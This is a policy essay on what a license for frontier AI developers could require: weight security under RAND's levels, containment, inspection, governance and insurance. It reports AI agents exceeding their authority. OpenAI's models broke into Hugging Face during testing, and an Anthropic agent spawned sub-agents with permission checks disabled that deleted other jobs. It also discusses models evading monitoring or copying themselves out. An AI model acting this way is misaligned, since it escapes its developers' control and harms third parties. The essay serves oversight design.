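Some risks come from how a company operates rather than from the properties of any one model. A spy might steal a secret training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. A model that customers use over the internet is more like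 the bank's product, because the developer keeps updating it and has to keep fending off attacks.

Schuett and colleagues add a practical reason to look at the company. They assume regulators are better able to judge whether a developer's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules.

A company could try to avoid such a law by splitting its research budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that this would be easy to notice in an industry with five to ten frontier firms in the United States.

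Regulating only the biggest spenders would not cover dangerous models made by other companies, such as a model well behind the frontier that could help somebody make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this problem but have less of an answer to it. They argue that the leading companies would still create distinctive risks, and they recommend investing heavily in defenses such as more resilient infrastructure.

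The Fable episode gave the objection some weight, since Anthropic found that a Chinese model could write the same exploit. More dangerous abilities could spread just as fast, and a company license would do little to contain them after that.

A company license also leaves open whether a particular model is safe to release. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a company-based regime would face many of the same issues as a model-based one, including how to detect and measure new capabilities. Ball has since favored a lighter approach to testing. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball discussed a voluntary "kick the tires" framework, which Frazier and Ball had proposed, on the podcast *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (May 2026).

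### Models at work before release

A license that applies only to release leaves a developer free to use a finished model internally indefinitely. Before an outside examiner had seen the model, the company could have it trade on financial markets, write code for its successor or watch for intruders on the company's network. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model that works against its developer's intentions could pass problems on to the models it helps to create and the security systems it helps to run.

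Drug approval is little help in deciding what to license. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug that never reaches the market usually sits on a shelf, where few people would bother to steal it, whereas an unreleased AI model may be among the most valuable things a company owns. They therefore ask whether approval should also cover large training runs, some later modifications, or the data centers where models are trained and stored.

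Salvador would also require approval for internal use, though the requirements would differ. For example, a model that only trusted employees can use might need fewer tests for bias. Enforcing this would be difficult. He considers secret training a "shallow" problem, because few data centers can handle a frontier training run and the spending is hard to hide. He counts unauthorized deployment, including inside the company, among the "deep" problems. Employees can use an unapproved model without advertising or customers, and from outside their work may look like any other computing.

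The law would also have to distinguish use from testing, since a developer cannot test a model without running it. Larkmoor's engineers might test a new model by asking it to repair a deliberately broken program on an isolated computer. If they let it change the software that runs the company, they are using it, even if they call this a trial. A workable rule could limit how many employees may work with an unapproved model and what it may access, such as live systems, money and the training of other models.

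Such limits would fit in a company license or an authorization to train, because either would already be in force when the first usable version of the model appeared. An inspector could check Larkmoor's compliance from access logs and interviews. To decide how strict the limits should be for a particular model, the agency would need results from tests run before the staff began using it in their work.

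## What could a license require for security and the protection of model weights?

A security failure can make other license conditions ineffective, even if the developer has met them in full. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a model that Larkmoor, the hypothetical developer, has tested and released behind strong safeguards. The thief can run the model without Larkmoor's identity checks, filters for dangerous requests or incident reporting. With some further training, the thief can also weaken the model's tendency to refuse. Suspending Larkmoor's license would not stop the thief, though it would cut off Larkmoor's paying customers.

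Stealing a model is far cheaper than building one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The owner may not notice the theft, because the original file stays in place. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them.

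### How a thief could get the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get a model's weights, sorted into nine groups. Hackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against other targets.

Some routes are familiar, such as guessing a password or exploiting outdated software. Others avoid the main defenses, for example by taking a forgotten copy from a less secure server. Attackers can also enter the building, tamper with a supplier's product, bribe or blackmail an employee, or get their own candidate hired. A USB cable that gives an outsider full control of a device sells for $180. The most extreme routes in the catalog are armed break-ins and military takeovers.

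Strength against one route does not make up for weakness against another, because the routes are so different. Excellent encryption is no help if an engineer with legitimate access takes a bribe. A license would therefore have to require adequate protection on every route instead of adding up points for good practice.

A frontier model's weights are easier to protect because they take up terabytes, while the text the model sends to customers is tiny by comparison. If hardware limited a connection to one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file would take more than three weeks to get out, yet the same connection could carry well over 100,000 words of English every second. Some of RAND's experts thought such a limit extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

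One of the 38 routes, distillation, requires no break-in. Someone asks a model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI warned that China-based companies were doing this to American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Developers can look for customers who send suspicious numbers of requests, but they cannot stop answering questions altogether, so a rival would have some way of catching up even if the weights were perfectly protected.

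### Five levels of protection

RAND sorts attackers by their resources and defines five security levels (SLs), each named for the strongest kind of attack it should probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Sample measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates |
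| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people for sensitive access, an insider threat program |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of the weights even during use, vetting of investors |
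| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much priority a government gives to stealing the weights. The attackers at SL4 can run more than a hundred operations a year, while SL5 covers the handful of operations that the most powerful states prioritize. At SL3, a developer has to assume that an attacker already has some unexpected access, so it needs two independent layers of security in case one fails. RAND recommends four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5.

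The experts largely agreed about the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the highest levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND presents its lists as a starting point for security teams, not as a complete standard. A regulator that copied them into a license would give them more authority than RAND does, especially at SL4 and SL5.

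### Where the leading developers stand

Security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. If the ratings are right, the companies can keep out most criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government.

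Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That lack of access is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, and also an argument for giving inspectors a legal right to examine such systems.

Since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic has applied its own security standard, ASL-3, which is easily confused with RAND's SL3. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, ASL-3 covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and states that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop those attackers. RAND's SL3 covers insiders such as disgruntled employees, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

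Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including two-person approval for access and limits on outgoing data. The public version of its report withholds caveats on six of them and does not identify the six. This is reasonable, since a list of weaknesses would help a thief, but it leaves customers and journalists unable to judge the controls. A regulator who could read the full text could judge them much better.

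Developers already have a commercial motive to protect model weights, which are expensive to produce. But a company deciding how much to spend on security will think mainly of its own losses, and a stolen model could be used against people who have no connection with the company. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to.

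### How an inspector would check

An inspector can check almost all of this without querying the model. At Larkmoor, she would start with the list of people and programs that may use the weights. She would sample entries from the access log, match each one to an approval, and look for accounts that belong to former employees. She would also search the network for other copies of the weights to check that the list is complete.

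An empty log may mean that nothing happened or that logging was off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology requests did not block anything that its human feedback contractors sent, because a setting had disabled them. The same setting disabled the record of what the filters would have flagged. An inspector who counted the flags would have found none and might have been reassured. A better check is to stage a forbidden action, such as an attempt to copy part of a weights file, and see whether an alarm goes off.

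She would confirm that the company has checked people's backgrounds before giving them access and watches for signs of trouble afterwards. She would also ask employees whether they can report a security problem without harming their careers. At SL4, RAND recommends occasional tests of employees' integrity, such as a staged bribe.

The supply chain takes longer to inspect, since RAND would have a developer at SL3 monitor everything it buys, including air conditioners. The supply chain also includes contractors. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few people at its data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it to reach models including Mythos Preview, then among its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic closed the route the day it found out, and that nobody took any weights.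 An inspector who visited only Anthropic's own offices could easily have missed the flaw.

The most direct check is to hire people to break in. At SL3, RAND calls for an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code, which should also test what a dishonest employee could do. The team could try to remove a dummy file the same size as the weights, so that a successful theft would be obvious and harmless. Outsiders already do similar work. A staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes a September 2026 effort under a bug-hunting program that used Anthropic's model against OpenAI's product.

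Break-in tests share a weakness with model evaluations. A successful break-in proves that there is a security hole, but testers may fail only because they lacked time or skill, and a foreign intelligence service will have more of both. A license based on security would still depend on imperfect tests, but the field has decades of experience and a fairly clear definition of failure.

The agency would not have to write every rule itself. RAND's lists include existing federal standards. The list for SL3, for example, includes NIST SP 800-171, a set of rules for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers.

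### A comparison with pathogen laboratories

The Federal Select Agent Program, for example, applies such checks to laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens. It had 226 registered entities at the end of 2023.

Before a laboratory can register, the FBI searches electronic records for anything that legally disqualifies it, and runs the same search on each person who needs access, according to the program's *FAQ* on security risk assessments. The laboratory also names a Responsible Official. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) expects this person to pass the FBI check, know the regulations, and have every registered area inspected at least once a year and any problems corrected.

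The laboratory then writes a security plan based on the risks at its own site. Government inspectors check the plan and the premises against the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Security* and mark each requirement as met, unmet or not applicable. The program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* sorts violations into low, moderate and serious, and the worst can lead to an immediate halt to some or all work.

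Most of this would transfer to AI. Larkmoor could name a responsible official, submit its engineers to FBI checks and write a plan for each data center. The former employees' accounts that could still open its weights folder would probably count as a serious violation. The government would have far fewer companies to inspect than it has laboratories, but each would be harder to inspect. A laboratory keeps its samples in a few secure rooms, while a frontier developer has to keep its weights in constant use for customers, often on machines in many data centers that belong to other companies. Anthropic expects the danger to grow as it adds providers whose security varies.

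The comparison fails on how much protection to require, because a new AI model is not on any list that classes it by risk. The checklist calls for "graded protection" according to the risk of the organism. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) put the most dangerous organisms in a separate class called Tier 1. It requires laboratories to assess people's suitability before they get access to a Tier 1 organism and to keep monitoring those people afterwards.

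### Keeping models in

The thief is usually an outsider or a dishonest employee, but an AI agent can also take actions that its developer never authorized. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reviews a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, during internal testing, exploited a flaw in another company's tool and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A license could treat containment as part of security by requiring developers to run new models in isolated environments, give them only the permissions they need, and keep logs that the models cannot alter.

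Many of the controls that protect model weights from theft also help contain the model. A limit on outgoing data slows a spy and would also slow a model trying to copy itself elsewhere. Containment is harder in one respect, because an agent often has legitimate access to the systems it might damage.

An inspector should check that nobody can start an unmonitored agent. In an accident at Anthropic, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Following outdated instructions, the agent started others with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. The company was monitoring neither the employee's AI use nor the extra agents, so it learned of the problem from the missing jobs. It believes the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own work, but has no record that could confirm this.

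She could check whether these barriers exist without evaluating the model, but to judge whether they are strong enough, she would need to know how good the model is at getting around them.

### Which level should a license require?

RAND deliberately leaves open how much security a given model needs. That presumably depends on what a thief could do with the model, so the agency would again have to rely on evaluations. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) follows the same logic in proposing that government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as they already classify nuclear facilities and biological laboratories.

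Congress could avoid some of the difficulty by setting a fixed minimum, such as SL3 for every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The agency would know the requirement before training began, and no developer could lower it by arranging a poor test result. RAND raises the similar possibility of applying protections by default to potentially risky models until somebody has assessed them.

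But SL3 is a poor minimum for a model that could help design a pandemic virus, because several governments could still steal the weights. It is also expensive for a large model that turns out to be harmless. To raise or lower the requirement, the agency needs evidence about the model before the final tests are done, because by then the weights have been on the developer's servers for months. Salvador's idea of matching security to forecast abilities addresses the timing problem but depends on good forecasts.

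Requiring the highest level, SL5, of every developer would let the agency dispense with evaluations, but it would amount to a ban on frontier development until somebody invented the missing equipment. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible with the technology then available and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security agencies. Some of the work could take years. If the December 2026 ratings are accurate, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have qualified for a license even under an SL4 requirement, and they might not have qualified under SL3.

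The agency could instead grant licenses at SL3 and set deadlines for SL4. This would give developers time to rebuild their data centers, and inspectors could check their progress. But the deadlines might slip whenever the leading companies were late, because a regulator would find it very hard to refuse them all at once.

Strict security also slows research. Some of RAND's experts would limit access to the weights to a few dozen people, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI expected some of the stricter controls on its testing infrastructure to slow its work. A developer gains little from working faster if a rival government can copy the result, so a slower company with secure weights may keep a longer lead. People who fear losing a race with China may still see the delay as a reason to require less security.

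### The conflict with open release

A developer that plans to publish its model's weights could not hold a license that requires guarding them, unless the law made an exception. RAND states that once a model is public, securing any particular copy has no value.

On July 24, 2026, more than 200 companies and organizations, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, argued for open weights in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open models let startups and universities build on advanced AI without paying to train it, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also defend open weights on security grounds, saying that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find faults in an open model that its developer missed. They add that closed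 models can also be breached, and that if everyone relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure.

The signers concede that a developer cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They want protections to be based on "real and demonstrated harms" and oppose premature restrictions. In 2023, by contrast, Microsoft proposed that developers should run highly capable models only in licensed data centers.

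Anthropic had not signed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he agreed that they widen access and strengthen competition. But he disputed that broad access necessarily favors defenders. He fears that an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a pandemic virus, while vaccines and other defenses would take years. He wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit from limits on open competitors, but that interest doesn't make his argument about biology wrong.

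Another objection is that an American license would not bind foreign developers. Chinese companies have embraced open weights, and researchers say this is narrowing China's gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). Guarding Larkmoor's weights achieves less if anyone can download a model nearly as good, but it may still delay the spread of equally capable models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, and adds that the gap has since narrowed. Even a few months can be valuable if defenders use them to repair their software, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos.

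The law could resolve the conflict by requiring separate permission to publish a model's weights. Larkmoor would guard every new model by default and could then apply to release the weights of a particular one. Its security record would be irrelevant to that application, because the release would end the protection. The agency would have to decide from tests whether the model is safe for anyone to have, including people who will retrain it, and it could not recall the weights if it approved the release by mistake.

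## What could a license require of a developer's owners, managers and governance?

Managers can undo most security measures. At Larkmoor, the hypothetical developer, an executive in a hurry to launch could open extra accounts, cancel a break-in test or tell the security team to drop an inquiry. An agency therefore has reason to ask who runs a developer, who owns it and who inside it can block such decisions. Financial regulators have the most practice at this, because bank customers can't judge the people who look after their savings.

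### How Britain vets its bankers

Before a British bank appoints a chief executive or a head of risk, it must satisfy itself that the candidate is fit and proper for the job and then apply to a regulator, which may approve the candidate only if it is also satisfied. An unresolved doubt therefore counts against the candidate. The regulator can also withdraw its approval later. These rules appear in *FIT Fit and Proper test for Employees and Senior Personnel* (2026), part of the handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound.

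The FCA's *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety* lists the regulator's most important considerations as a person's honesty, integrity and reputation, their competence and capability, and their financial soundness. Financial soundness concerns the candidate's own affairs, such as unpaid court debts, and is separate from the capital that a bank must hold. The competence required depends on the job and the firm. The directors as a group must also understand the firm's activities, so one director can make up for what another doesn't know.

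Officials apply these criteria case by case. A criminal conviction doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. The regulator considers how serious and how old the offense is, whether it bears on the job, and whether the person has reformed. Dishonesty always counts, even in private life, and even a small fraud will probably lead to rejection. Lawful opinions on social media generally don't count, however controversial. An American agency would do well to copy that rule, since officials could use a character test against political opponents.

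Since 2016, Britain has also attached personal duties to the most senior jobs in banking. Jones reports for Reuters that lawmakers asked for the regime because few bankers had faced consequences for the financial crisis. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, traces it to a parliamentary report that called for a change in banks' culture. After the crisis, regulators often could not show which manager was responsible for a failure, because committees had made the decisions.

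Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities, which the regulator keeps on file. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator looks up who was in charge of that area. It can fine or ban that manager only if it proves that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken, however much harm the bank did. For less senior employees who could still do serious damage, the bank carries out the fit-and-proper test itself every year.

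### Who may own a bank or a reactor

American regulators vet a bank's founders before it opens. They submit biographical and financial reports on themselves, and federal law lists the "general character and fitness" of the bank's management among the factors in deciding whether to grant deposit insurance.

Anyone who later buys a bank faces the same scrutiny. Under the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, anyone seeking control of a bank must give the federal regulator 60 days' notice. Owning 25 percent of the voting shares counts as control, and regulators may presume control at 10 percent if the shares trade publicly. The regulator can block the purchase if the buyer's competence, experience or integrity suggests that it would endanger depositors or the public. If the regulator does nothing, the purchase goes ahead, just as a model release would have under S. 5616.

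Nuclear law is stricter about nationality. The Atomic Energy Act forbids the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license a commercial reactor to a company if the commission has reason to believe that the company is owned, controlled or dominated by a foreigner, a foreign corporation or a foreign government. This rule applies however safe the reactor is. In 2012, a licensing board held that UniStar could not get a license for a new reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland because the French utility EDF owned all of the company. Congress relaxed the rule in 2024 for owners from India and most members of the OECD, a group of mainly wealthy democracies.

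A company with a smaller foreign stake can sometimes get a reactor license by agreeing to a plan that keeps the foreign investor out of decisions on safety and security. Such a plan would suit AI developers better than a flat ban. MGX, an investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has put money into OpenAI and xAI without controlling either. An agency reviewing a minority investor like MGX would mainly want to know what the investor gets besides shares, such as a board seat, early access to models or a say in where the data centers go.

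### Do the tests work?

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) found that the regime had led senior people to take more responsibility for their actions and had made it easier to hold them to account, according to Regulation Tomorrow's 2020 summary of the same title. About 95 percent of the firms surveyed saw a positive effect on individual behavior.

That evidence is weaker than it sounds. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered 120 firms, less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 that the PRA regulates. The firms were also answering their own regulator, which gave them a reason to respond favorably. And the survey recorded firms' opinions of their employees' behavior, which doesn't show that banks became safer.

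Enforcement figures are hard to interpret too. Jones found that lawyers were surprised by how few sanctions had followed. Managers may have behaved better because they feared punishment, or regulators may have struggled to prove their cases. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020), the PRA acknowledged that cases take a long time and said it regarded the regime mainly as a supervisory tool. So the regime's main value may be that supervisors know whom to contact when they have a concern. In 2025, the British government proposed reforms meant to halve the burden on firms while keeping the basic design.

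The best-known failure came before the regime, in 2010, when British regulators approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister and former local politician, as chair of the Co-operative Bank. They had met him and knew he had little banking experience, but relied on two more experienced deputy chairs to make up for it. In 2013, the bank turned out to be £1.5 billion short of capital. Flowers told a parliamentary committee that it had about £3 billion in assets, when the true figure was about £47 billion. He later pleaded guilty to possessing drugs, and the FCA banned him from the industry in 2018. Many of the bank's worst loans came from a merger completed before he became chair, so a better chair might not have saved it, but he was plainly a poor choice to get it out of trouble.

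A second case shows how long it can take to correct a judgment about someone's honesty. In 2016, Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter criticizing a colleague he had recruited. The regulators fined him in 2018 but let him keep his job. In 2019, he approved a letter to the FCA that misdescribed his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He left the bank in 2021, and the FCA decided to ban him in 2023. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025, six years after he approved the letter, which is enough time for an AI developer to train several generations of models.

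These cases suggest that a fit-and-proper test is good at excluding people with a documented bad record but less good at predicting how a respected candidate will behave. The test would be harder to apply in AI, because nobody has 20 years' experience of running a frontier developer, whereas bankers take professional examinations and have long careers that a regulator can review. There are also so few frontier developers that it would be very hard to tell from their record whether the test was working.

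### Conditions for an AI developer

If the agency that licenses Larkmoor borrowed from these regimes, it could start by requiring the company to name an officer answerable for safety. The agency would interview Larkmoor's candidate, and her statement of responsibilities would cover the evaluation report, the security plan and incident reports. An officer who cannot stop anything would be there mainly to take the blame, so she would need her own budget, direct access to the board and some protection against dismissal. The agency could require Larkmoor to give notice before removing her, and then ask her why she is leaving. The chief executive should also have a statement, because otherwise he could overrule her and leave her to answer for the result.

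A license could also require a committee of independent directors with the power to stop a release. The committee would need to see the evaluation results early enough to act on them, and its power should also cover internal use of a model. An inspector could compare the committee's minutes with what the engineers knew at the time. If the committee had never delayed anything, the inspector would want to know whether anyone had ever reported a problem to it.

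Much of that news comes from employees who are willing to speak up. California's SB 53 forbids large frontier developers to punish certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, and requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. It covers only those whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson or an outside contractor who notices something may have no protection. A license could protect them as well, and could ban contracts that require people to keep quiet about the developer. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public and said it had never taken anyone's shares away.

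An outside auditor would check whether these arrangements work in practice, which is separate from testing the model. The auditor might take ten recent releases and trace each approval back to the person who gave it, the evidence she had and the objections she received. The agency could assign auditors itself, or require Larkmoor to get its consent before changing auditors, to stop the company from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one.

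Finally, the agency could require approval for any change in control. In February 2026, the rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so the person in charge stayed the same, but xAI got a parent with other businesses and obligations. No agency had to decide whether that mattered for the safety of xAI's models. A rule like the one for banks would also cover an investor who gradually buys up the shares of a listed developer.

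### The Joint Commitment

Six companies have agreed to some of this voluntarily. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a document that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

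1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. The risks covered include cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
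4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Nearly all of this concerns the organization. The companies did not agree to any test a model must pass or any level of danger at which they would withhold it. Banks use a similar arrangement, in which business units manage their own risks, a second team checks them, and auditors check both.

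The signing followed months of incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other companies' systems. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but no one announced a way to enforce it. He said he was considering a board of ten people to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were already "accepting responsibility".

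The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when officials met with the companies. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

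A company could meet all these deadlines without changing much. It could hire an auditor on December 31 and write itself undemanding standards in January. The dates are still somewhat useful, because by February outsiders will be able to ask each company to name its auditor and committee members, and a company would find it awkward to refuse.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have in place

OpenAI is already under firmer obligations because it began as a charity. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring into a for-profit public benefit corporation in October 2025. Under the conditions they set, the nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.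 A safety and security committee of the nonprofit's board can require precautions, including halting the release of a model. The committee's chair cannot sit on the corporation's board but can observe its meetings. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

A license could feasibly require a committee with the power to stop a release, since officials have already obtained one at OpenAI. But the attorneys general had leverage only because OpenAI had a charity to protect, and they have no comparable leverage over Google, Meta or xAI.

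Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, designed its own governance arrangements. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and would gradually gain the right to choose a majority of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under its safety policy, the company also has a Responsible Scaling Officer and a channel for employees to report breaches of the policy.

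| Possible license condition | Joint Commitment | OpenAI's terms with the attorneys general | Anthropic's own arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named officer answerable for safety | None | None | Yes, answerable to the company |
| Board committee that can stop a release | Committee oversees and receives reports | Yes | Trust helps choose the board |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None | None | Internal reporting channel |
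| Outside auditor | Yes, chosen by the company | None | Outside review of some risk reports |
| Approval of changes in control | None | Advance notice of major governance changes | None from government |

### A promise and a condition

A company can withdraw a safety commitment that only it controls, as Anthropic did. In the first version of its safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not maintain the safeguards that their dangers required. In February 2026, it removed its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

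The argument may be right, but nobody outside the company had to agree with it. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework, but the developer writes that framework itself. It can make material changes without asking permission, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

If the pause had been a condition of a license, Anthropic would have had to ask the agency to remove it, and dropping it without approval would have put the license at risk. Officials could have agreed, refused or offered a compromise, such as a shorter pause. A condition could also apply to every American frontier developer at once, so a company that paused would not lose its lead to domestic competitors. This would remove much of Anthropic's reason for withdrawing the promise, but not its concern about foreign developers.

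A license condition can weaken too. Officials might give in to the leading developers over a pause, just as they might over a security deadline, but they would have to do so in a public decision, which a later administration could reverse. To trigger a pause, an evaluation would have to establish that a model has become dangerous enough to require better safeguards.

### Good governance and unsafe models

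A company can have all of these arrangements and still release a dangerous model. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this, but within days nearly all the employees had threatened to leave, Altman had returned, and most of the directors who had removed him had left. An outside law firm later concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust and that his conduct did not require his removal. Whoever was right, a committee with the power to stop a release may be unable to use it against a popular chief executive and a staff whose wealth depends on the company's shares.

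OpenAI's experience in 2026 raises a different worry, that a committee's power to halt releases may not cover tests inside the company, and that the committee can act only on the information it receives. According to Basu, The New York Times revealed on the day of the Joint Commitment that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The attorneys general had secured the power to halt releases for OpenAI's committee the previous October.

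Honest and competent managers cannot guarantee a safe model, because developers do not yet know how to make a powerful model reliably safe. A conscientious safety officer could follow the best available practice and still approve a model that turns out to be dangerous. Bank regulators have more evidence to work with, since centuries of bank failures help them judge whether a bank is lending prudently.

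Supporters of governance conditions can reply that these conditions give the regulator someone to hold responsible. After the hacking incidents, a regulator working under British rules would first have asked whose statement of responsibilities covered the testing of new models, and then what that person did about the warnings. Messages that had no effect inside the company would have become the best evidence against whoever ignored them, and executives who know this have a reason to answer them. The agency could also suspend a license without waiting for harm if it found that managers had bypassed the committee, even if the model was harmless.

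Some good candidates would refuse a job that made them personally responsible, and those who took it might put less in writing or insist on so many signatures that nobody really decides. "Reasonable steps" means little until the industry or the agency has settled what a reasonable developer does. The threat of a fine or a ban deters only officers who think the regulator will eventually prove its case. If a model has already done serious damage by then, punishing the officer does little for the people it hurt. In Britain, for example, most of the money from such fines goes to the Treasury.

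## What could a license require by way of money to cover harm?

A license could require a developer to have financial assurance, such as insurance, before it operates, as American law has long required of nuclear plants and rocket companies. Suspending a license or punishing an officer does not compensate the people a model has hurt, and the developer may have no money left to pay the damages it owes them. Liability insurance pays only what the developer legally owes, so its value to victims also depends on liability rules such as those in the SAFE AI Act.

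### Nuclear power: private insurance, then a shared pool

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the owners of large reactors to carry as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell, according to the statute's text on OpenJurist. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* lists that amount as $500 million for each site in 2025.

If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors taking part, this second layer comes to about $15 billion, and a possible 5 percent surcharge brings the total to just over $16 billion. Owners pay most or all of their share only after an accident. If the money runs out, Congress has to consider further relief, but victims have no guarantee of full payment.

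The first layer is cheap. In 2025, a site with one reactor paid an average of $1.1 million for its $500 million of cover, or about 0.2 percent of the amount insured. The layer also worked after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, roughly half of what the first layer then held.

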